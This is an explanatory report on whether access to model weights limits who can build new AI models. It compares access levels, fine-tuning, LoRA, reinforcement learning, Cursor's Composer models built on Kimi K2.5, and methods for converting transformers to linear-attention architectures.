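# Is access to model weights the bottleneck for making new AI models?

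## What it takes to make a new model from an old one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually over many examples. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical values that a model learns in order to meet an objective its developers set. Weights can only be used with an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that determines which numbers are multiplied together and how one layer of the model feeds the next. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run the model. Engineers use "parameters", a near-synonym for weights, when counting them, so a model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion such numbers.

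Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three words come to about four tokens on average, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. At each step the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Developers train a model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, which is long and expensive, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's skills and behavior. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the existing weights further on a comparatively small dataset. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model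 attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it generated itself.

Engineers call weights "frozen" in two senses. One is that training is over and the weights no longer change, as in a model that is serving customers. The other is that a training method leaves the weights fixed while it trains other parts, such as a small set of numbers added alongside them. In both cases, anyone with a copy of the weights can still start training all of them again.

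A derived model reuses another model's weights or is trained on its outputs. A developer can make one in three ways. The first is to train the old weights further. The second is to convert the architecture, replacing parts of the model's structure while keeping most of the weights. The third is to distil, which means training a separate model, the student, on signals from the old one, the teacher. The student may differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and it need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

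### Levels of access to someone else's model

The ways an outsider can make a new model from an old one depend on what access the old model's owner allows. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, usually an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

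The lowest level of access is text. The customer sends a prompt and reads the answer, sometimes with the chain of thought, which is the working the model writes out before answering. Of the three routes, this permits only output distillation, which means training a student model on text the teacher model wrote. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an output distillation method, calls text-only access the "practical reality" for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude.

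Token probabilities give a student model more to learn from than text, which shows only the token the teacher picked. Probabilities also show which other tokens it might have picked and how likely each one was. Full logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more. OpenAI's API returns at most 20 alternatives per position, according to its reference. This cap matters less than the difference in numbers suggests, because developers with full access often keep only the top few scores to save storage, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

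The bigger obstacle is that the newest models may not return probabilities at all. According to the same guide, most frontier models, the most capable of their day, do not expose logits. Google added token probabilities to its Gemini API in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but a user has since complained in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got probabilities from some GPT-5-series models with reasoning switched off, but hit server errors on several when they asked for more than one alternative. Neither company has confirmed these customers' test results in the threads. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider can analyse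 probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which gives an owner one reason to withhold them.

The third level is fine-tuning on the owner's servers. The customer uploads examples, the owner trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer queries that version through the API. This is a restricted form of the further-training route, because the owner chooses the models and methods on offer, keeps the resulting file and can withdraw access to it. OpenAI is now withdrawing this access. Its guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from active customers after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 itself on January 14, 2027.

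Someone with a full copy of the weights can train the model further by any method, convert its architecture, and use its complete probabilities to teach a student model. The student can also learn to imitate the teacher's hidden states, the intermediate values inside the network, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the standard signals for developers with full access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes access to weights as strictly stronger than access to probabilities, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. Neither of the two middle levels, fine-tuning and access to probabilities, includes the other, because an owner can sell fine-tuning without showing probabilities or show probabilities without selling fine-tuning.

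| What the outsider has | Further training | Architecture conversion | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | No | No | On text only |
| Token probabilities | No | No | On text and the likeliest alternatives |
| Fine-tuning on the owner's servers | Within the owner's limits; the owner keeps the result | No | On text from the fine-tuned version |
| Full copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | On text, full probabilities and hidden states |

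Auditors have proposed an arrangement that falls just short of the last row. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. So someone can work on a model's weights without possessing them.

Access to a model's weights is useful only to someone who can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. At reduced precision, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. At its original precision, it needs at least eleven, or about $300,000, and fine-tuning all its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. A large company can easily afford these chips, but they are a major expense for a university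 group.

Two kinds of control correspond to these levels. Weight-access controls are security measures and export rules that limit who may hold a copy of the weights. Output-access controls limit who may query a model, how much they may query it, and what the answers reveal.

### The other inputs

Access to an old model is one input among several. The others are chips, data, training environments, skilled people and unpublished methods.

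Chips supply compute, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A standard approximation gives the compute for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the product to a running total. Working out how each weight should change takes roughly four more.

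Pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 150,000 times less. If one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a reasonable assumption for an H100), pre-training takes about 500 chip-years and fine-tuning about 29 chip-hours.

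The formula covers only a single run, not the failed and exploratory runs before it. For models that use only part of their weights on each token, it should count only the weights in use. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the text it trains on, which takes compute beyond what the formula counts.

The data needed is text for pre-training and worked examples for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also uses training environments, which are programs that give a model a task, such as fixing a software bug, and automatically score its attempt. Skilled people choose the data and environments and fix what breaks.

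Unpublished methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes architectural designs, ways of cleaning data, and post-training techniques that can raise a model's capability sharply without the expense of full retraining. According to the study, a thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply the method.

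### A test for bottlenecks

One way to find the bottleneck among these inputs is to give a developer more of one, hold the rest fixed, and see what it can then build. After repeating this for each input from the same starting point, we can identify the bottleneck as the input that makes the largest difference.

The test is less precise than it sounds. A developer either has a copy of the weights or doesn't, but it can have any number of chips, so someone has to decide how many more chips are comparable to gaining the weights. Inputs also work together, so more chips may do nothing for a team without data. Most of all, the result depends on what the developer is trying to build.

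Suppose a small firm with sixteen chips wants an inexpensive model that sorts insurance letters. The pre-training run above would take it more than thirty years, while the fine-tuning run, which starts from existing weights, would take under two hours. The firm can download adequate weights for free, but it probably lacks a few thousand well-labelled letters. A copy of a secret frontier model would add little and cost more to run.

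If a company with several thousand chips and a good team wanted a general model near the frontier, getting the weights of a leading closed model would achieve that the same day. Getting more chips or data would not work as fast. The right weights are therefore sufficient for this goal, or close to it, but how far a developer can get without them is disputed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released models in late 2024 and early 2025 that were competitive with leading US closed models on several benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least in part to algorithmic innovations, among which they count distillation from reasoning models.

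The third goal is the next frontier model, one better than any that exists. The leading laboratory already has the best weights, so its limits must lie in the other inputs. A rival that obtained those weights would catch up and then face the same limits, perhaps with fewer chips. Output distillation looks even less useful for this goal. Further training by reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher, so the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a student cannot surpass its teacher is too strong as a general rule, but that training also requires chips and environments.

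### Two positions on what to protect

One view is that weights deserve the most protection because they embody nearly all the investment. RAND describes them as the product of everything hard about training an advanced model: the compute (with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra), the data and the algorithmic improvements. On this view, someone who steals the weights avoids that work and expense, and hardly needs the other inputs that the original developer did.

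The opposing position is that competitors can acquire a model's capabilities without access to its weights. A closed-weight developer sells its model's text to the public, and any answer could be used to train another model. Its employees know its methods, and they change jobs and give talks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation. If a competitor can get most of what it wants in these ways, guarding the weights protects a developer less than their price suggests.

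The two positions are less opposed than they look. RAND's later study presents the protection of methods as an addition to weight security, and nobody on the first side denies that outputs carry information. The dispute is mainly over how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can acquire from text alone, and at what cost. The positions also address different concerns. RAND's 2024 study is largely about someone using a stolen model without restrictions, which requires no new training. Weights could therefore be worth guarding even if access to them is not the bottleneck for making new models.

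## Further training of weights one already holds

Anyone who holds a model's weights can continue training from where the original developer stopped. The methods differ in how many weights they change and what the model learns from. The smallest runs take a few chip-hours, and the largest use more compute than the original pre-training.

### How the methods work

In full fine-tuning, the developer collects examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates an error from the probability the model gave to each token of the right answers. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next batch. Engineers usually keep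 these adjustments small so that the model does not lose what it has already learned.

Further training takes much more memory than running the model. Adam, a widely used rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights, keeps two running averages for every weight. With the weight itself and its gradient, that makes four numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 gigabytes, which needs seven 80-gigabyte chips, before the program stores any intermediate values.

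Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with the sum:

W + BA

Suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26,214,400 weights. The engineer picks a rank, here 16, which sets how thin the new matrices are. B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold 163,840 numbers, 160 times fewer than W. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model.

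The saving is larger still if engineers adapt only some of the matrices. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reports that LoRA cut the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000 and appeared to perform as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. LoRA saves much less arithmetic, only about two of the six operations per weight and token, because the program still has to run every token through the frozen weights and carry the error back through them.

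After training, an engineer can add BA to W once and run the model at its original speed, or keep B and A in a small separate file, which is useless without W.

Fine-tuning examples are better suited to teaching a task than a whole subject. To teach a subject, developers use continued pre-training, in which the model goes back to predicting the next token in a large body of text, usually from one field. The maker of the coding tool Cursor did this for its model Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them on any one token. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained it on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended them to 256,000, and a brief round of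 fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.

The team also tested whether continued pre-training improves the results of later training. It gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put all three versions through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after continued pre-training, the higher its final score.

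Reinforcement learning uses scored attempts in place of worked examples. In the variant Cursor uses, the model tries each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training pushes the model toward each passing attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failing one with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The base model therefore has to succeed at least occasionally, which is a good reason to start from a strong one.

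### What further training costs

By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training a model with 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13), or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Pre-training takes 4,500 times as much compute because it uses 4,500 times as many tokens and the number of parameters is the same.

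If one chip again delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, pre-training takes 2.4 million chip-hours and fine-tuning takes 533. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, pre-training costs $4.8 million and fine-tuning costs about $1,070. Four billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning, and many projects use far fewer.

The comparison leaves out the cost of writing or buying the examples, which can easily exceed $1,070. It is also a poor guide to the cost of continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, on which a developer can spend as much as it likes. Cursor is an example of a developer that has spent heavily on such training.

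### Commercial models built on open weights

Cursor released Composer 1.5 in February 2026. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor built it from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, using 20 times more reinforcement learning. The announcement does not name that model but states that post-training used more compute than pre-training.

Composer 2 followed in March. Users worked out that its base was Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not mentioned. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed that the model had an open-source base and said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Cursor put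 its own share of the compute for that model at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

So Cursor spent about three times the base's compute on Composer 2 and between five and six times on Composer 2.5. These are the company's own percentages, published without the FLOP counts behind them. They also measure spending, which is a poor guide to where a model's ability comes from. Test scores before and after Cursor's training are more informative:

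| Test (percent solved) | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Further training helped most on the work that Cursor trained for. The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor assembled from its own engineers' coding sessions and runs in the same software environment it uses for training. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the gain is 11 to 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mainly of isolated bug fixes, the gain is nearly nine points using Cursor's measurement of the base model and under one point using Moonshot's. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the two models' performance on this test as similar.

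Still, Cursor's further training improved Kimi K2.5 enough to change its ranking. On CursorBench, the unmodified model trailed GLM-5, another open-weight model, by almost seven points. Composer 2, the model Cursor trained from it, beat GLM-5 by almost nineteen points and came within three points of GPT-5.4, the best closed model in the comparison. Composer 2.5, trained from the same starting weights on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points above Composer 2. For one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a working codebase, had the model rebuild it, and used the existing tests to check the result.

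Most firms that build on open weights probably do something far more modest. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises support cases. The committees found that Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer for any of this.

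### Fine-tuning on the owner's servers

A customer who fine-tunes a closed-weight model through the API never holds the resulting weights. The owner may store the customer's version as a LoRA file and apply it to a shared copy of the frozen base weights whenever the customer sends a request. Even if the owner handed over the file, the customer could not run it without the base weights.

The owner can also use filters to reject training data, although Chan and colleagues note that these may be easy to get around. If the owner retires the model, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4.1, the customer can use its examples to fine-tune another model. But the customer has to pay for the training again, and the new base model may respond differently.

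Researchers have made little use of these services. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 137 papers that used closed models and found that the researchers did almost nothing with them except send prompts. From these and another 258 papers whose methods required access to weights, it concluded that continued pre-training is possible only with the weights, and that fine-tuning mostly requires them because closed APIs allow so little customisation. The papers it examined date from 2019 to 2024, but OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning suggests that the services have become less useful since then.

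Hosting matters much less when the weights are open. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot stated that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a cloud company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks ran the model as it attempted its training tasks, but Cursor computed the weight changes on its own cluster and sent them to Fireworks after every step. If the partnership ended, Cursor would still have the weights and could run them elsewhere. It would not have this option if it lost access to OpenAI's models, which it also offers to its users. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to cut off that access on November 12, 2026, then granted a temporary extension with no stated end date.

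Moonshot cannot take back a model that others have downloaded, but governments can discourage its use. Cursor told the House committees it was considering moving away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

### How far the base limits the result

If further training can only bring out what a base already contains, then whoever controls the best bases also controls how good derived models can become. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly in terms of a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt:

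pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of about 92 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large k is closer to a measure of what it can do at all.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities of 20 and 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises the first probability to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 percent, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50. The trained model is much more useful, but it can never solve the second problem.

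In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained versions' answers, so they could have produced those answers themselves. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

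In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia replied that such experiments stop too early. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and trained it further for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The starting model failed some puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, and after the further training it solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

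Cursor has since added evidence from a far larger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that, on tasks held out of training, both the average score and best-of-K (the score when only the best of several attempts counts) rose throughout reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training cannot explain the rise, because it had finished before the measurements began. But Cursor tested its own product on tasks it chose, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

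These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that fails 256 times may still have some chance of success, since one that succeeds once in a million attempts would nearly always fail all 256. Training can also build abilities in stages. A model that never solves the hard version of a puzzle may sometimes solve an easy one, and practice on the easy one can help it learn to solve the hard one. Cursor did something similar when it selected and created harder tasks as Composer 2.5 improved. Yue and colleagues are probably right about short training on familiar subjects, but ProRL gives good reason to doubt that the limit holds for long training on unfamiliar ones.

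The theoretical limit may not matter much to a developer. A base model that gets one answer right in 256 is of little use to a customer who cannot tell which answer is right. Making the model reliably right is worth a lot of money, whether or not that counts as a new ability.

### Reusing weights over several generations

Further training does not change a model's size or most of its structure. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues in *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) that this makes reuse a poor long-term strategy. The paper considers a developer that builds each year's model on the previous year's instead of training one from scratch.

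Its first argument concerns compute. If a developer's budget grows by a factor of r each year, all its earlier runs together are small beside the latest one. Even perfect reuse of everything spent before multiplies this year's compute by at most:

r / (r − 1)

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, the rate Epoch used, the limit is about 1.3. When Epoch also counted improvements in algorithms, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.5 a year, which lowers the limit to 1.1.

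The other argument is that reusing old weights means keeping their architecture. A newer architecture may learn more from the same compute, and a developer that keeps the old weights gets only a fraction of that benefit, which Epoch called β. Epoch's equations imply that, in the long run, reuse beats a fresh start only if β is greater than (r − 1) / r, where r now includes algorithmic progress. If r is 10.5 times a year, β has to be above roughly 0.9. Epoch therefore expected developers to stop reusing weights after a few generations, if they tried it at all, and thought it more promising to use the old model as a teacher for a new one.

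Epoch's first argument assumes that the developer's own spending grows as fast as the frontier's. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is in a very different position. In the example of the 32-billion-parameter model, it gets a model with 4,501 times the compute it paid for. Cursor is much closer to Epoch's case. By the same measure, starting from Kimi K2.5 multiplied Cursor's own compute by about 1.3 for Composer 2 and 1.2 for Composer 2.5.

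The argument about architecture looks weaker than it did in 2023. Many recent improvements are post-training methods, which a developer can apply to an existing model without changing its architecture, so β for them is close to 1. Developers can also replace parts of an old architecture and keep most of the weights. Cursor avoided a long chain of inherited models by starting both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint.

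Even so, Cursor next chose to train a model from scratch, as Epoch would have recommended. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training this much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, from June, puts the figure at ten to twenty times and describes the model as comparable in size to Opus and GPT and meant for work beyond coding. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). If "ten times" is relative to Composer 2.5's total compute, the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 would be about 1.5 percent of the new run's. Reusing Kimi's weights would have saved very little compute and required Cursor to keep a model of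 Kimi's size and design.

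## Converting a trained model to another architecture

Architecture conversion gets around part of Epoch's objection to reusing old weights. Researchers replace some of a trained model's layers with layers of a different design, then train the result briefly until it works again. The new model is about the same size as the original and retains much of what the original learned in pre-training.

Conversions usually replace attention layers, which require a lot of computation on long texts. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, contains two main kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each token separately. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones by comparing each token with every token before it. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs about 5 billion, a hundred times as many.

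Long texts also take up memory, because the program stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in a KV cache. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache of Pythia-1B, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, grew from about 130 megabytes at 1,000 tokens to 2.1 gigabytes at 16,000. The converted version needed 34 megabytes at any length. When each model ran the number of simultaneous requests that suited it best, the converted one generated text 8.5 times faster after a prompt of 16,000 tokens, but a third slower after a prompt of 1,000.

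A developer with enough compute can build a model from the start with layers that need less compute than ordinary attention. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak et al., 2026) names Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Nano as open-weight models that mix both kinds of layer. Conversion suits someone who has a good older model and does not want to pay for pre-training again.

### How linear attention works

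For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token n, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

y_n = Σ exp(q_n · k_i / √d) v_i ÷ Σ exp(q_n · k_i / √d)

Both sums run over every token i from 1 to n, and d is the length of the vectors. If we leave out the scaling by √d, the formula for a whole text is softmax(QK^T)V. QK^T is a table with one row and one column per token, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. Because the exponential applies to each pair of query and key, the program cannot add up the keys and values before it knows the query.

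Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a feature map, a function that turns one vector into another. The query is now a common factor in every term and can move outside the sums:

y_n = φ(q_n)^T [Σ φ(k_i) v_i^T] ÷ φ(q_n)^T [Σ φ(k_i)]

The first bracket is a matrix, S, and the second is a vector, z. Together they form a running state. When a new token arrives, the program adds one term to each and then reads off the result:

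new S = old S + φ(k) v^T

new z = old z + φ(k)

output = φ(q)^T S ÷ φ(q)^T z

The program can then discard the token's key and value. If each vector has 128 numbers, S and z together hold 16,512 numbers, however long the text is. A KV cache adds 256 numbers per token, so it is larger than S and z combined after 65 tokens and about 500 times larger after 32,000.

A feature map that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely long vectors, so any usable feature map is an approximation. Many conversion methods train the feature map, using φ(x) = f(Wx + b), where f is a simple fixed function and W and b are new weights.

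Newer designs change the update rule. Mamba, a state-space model, first multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the current token, which lets it fade out old information. If that factor is fixed at one, Mamba's central calculation is linear attention with different variable names. Gated DeltaNet also erases part of what the state holds for the current key before it writes the new value. Because the calculations are similar, the weights that computed queries, keys and values in the old layer are good starting weights for the new one.

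The engineer copies everything outside the attention layers: the feed-forward layers, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and the final layer that produces the logits. Methods differ in how much of this they retrain.

### The first methods, from 2024

*Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) introduced SUPRA, which swaps in linear attention, replaces the division by z with a more stable normalization, and trains the whole model to predict the next token, with no separate imitation stage. Converting Mistral 7B took 100 billion tokens, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 8 trillion in its pre-training. At the reported speed of 4,300 tokens per second per H100, that is about 6,460 chip-hours, or $12,900 at the $2 hourly rent assumed earlier. The model's score fell from 62.4 to 34.2 on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent.

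In SUPRA's tests on one-billion-parameter models, the quality of a converted model depended heavily on the original's training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, a linear model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens scored 54.7. A model converted from a transformer pre-trained on the same number of tokens scored 51.7, even after training on 10 billion more. A model converted from a transformer trained on 1.6 trillion tokens scored 57.0. That transformer was also trained on a different mix of data, so the longer training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that conversion makes sense only when someone else has already trained a much better model than the converter could.

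Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, used the original model as a teacher. Their method, MOHAWK, converts attention layers to a version of Mamba in three stages:

1. **Match the mixing matrices.** An attention layer's softmax table records how much each earlier token contributes to each later one. A Mamba layer has an equivalent table, although the program does not normally write it out. Training gives both layers the same input and adjusts the Mamba layer to reduce the distance between the two tables.
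2. **Match the hidden states.** Training now compares what the two blocks put out and reduces that difference. In both of these stages every new layer gets its input from the teacher, so engineers can train all the layers in parallel.
3. **Distil the whole model.** The engineer copies the remaining weights into the student and trains it from end to end to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The feed-forward weights can stay frozen with little loss, which more than halves the number of weights in training.

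Bick and colleagues applied this to Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 150 billion tokens. The three stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens. The converted model averaged 62.6 percent on six tests of language and common sense, compared with 64.9 percent for the original and 59.6 percent for a similar Mamba model trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens.

Most of the improvement over the third stage alone came from adding the second. With 5 billion tokens in every case, the third stage alone gave an average of 54.5, the second and third together 62.3, and all three 62.7. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* trained its models with the same three stages.

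LoLCATs, by Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), needs only two stages and far less training. In the first, the engineer freezes the original model, adds feature maps to its attention layers, and runs both softmax and linear attention on the same inputs. Only the feature maps are trained, until the two outputs are close. Each layer passes the softmax result to the next, so errors in one layer's linear attention don't affect the training of later layers. In the second stage, the engineer switches to linear attention and trains the attention weights with LoRA to predict the next token, which recovers the remaining lost quality. The feed-forward weights never change, so they match the original's exactly and could be used to trace where the model came from.

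Converting Llama 3 8B took 40 million tokens across both stages, while pre-training it took 15 trillion, or 375,000 times as many. Zhang and colleagues also converted Llama 3.1 70B in 144 H100-hours and Llama 3.1 405B in about 454. At $2 per H100-hour, those conversions would cost roughly $290 and $910.

LoLCATs keeps softmax attention for the latest 64 tokens in each layer and uses linear attention for everything earlier. Llama 3 8B scored 66.6 on MMLU. Its converted version scored 52.8 with the 64-token window and 23.8, about the level of guessing, without it. The imitation stage matters more in large models. The converted 70B model scored 67.7 with it and 28.7 without it, compared with 78.8 for the original. On the other five tests the losses were small, and the 8B model's average rose slightly.

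### Conversions since 2025

Later methods still imitate individual layers first and then train the whole model. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost under $2,000. The paper described the converted models' quality as close to that of the originals, but later tests by another group put this in doubt.

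Moudgil and colleagues convert a transformer to Mamba through an intermediate stage that uses linear attention. They first train feature maps to imitate softmax. They then use the result to initialize a Mamba layer whose extra parts have no effect at first, and train nearly the whole model on ordinary text. When they distilled directly into Mamba, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) stayed above 100. With the intermediate stage it fell to 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original transformer. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which replaced results affected by a programming error.

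OPAL, a method from Raje and colleagues, converts three quarters of a model's attention layers to Gated DeltaNet. Converting Qwen3-4B took 3 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba reports pre-training the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion.

| Method | Original model | Tokens for conversion | Share of original pre-training tokens | Cost | Score, original → converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPRA (2024) | Mistral 7B | 100 billion | about 1.3% | about 6,460 H100-hours | MMLU: 62.4 → 34.2 |
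| MOHAWK (2024) | Phi-1.5 | 3 billion | 2% | – | Six-test average: 64.9 → 62.6 |
| LoLCATs (2024) | Llama 3 8B | 40 million | 0.0003% | 144 H100-hours for a 70B model | MMLU: 66.6 → 52.8 |
| RADLADS (2025) | Qwen2.5 7B | 350–700 million | under 0.005% | under $2,000 for a 72B model | Mathematics average, measured by Raje and colleagues: 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Attention to Mamba (2026) | Pythia-1B | 10 billion | 3.3% | 261 A100-hours | Ten-test average: 45.3 → 42.6 |
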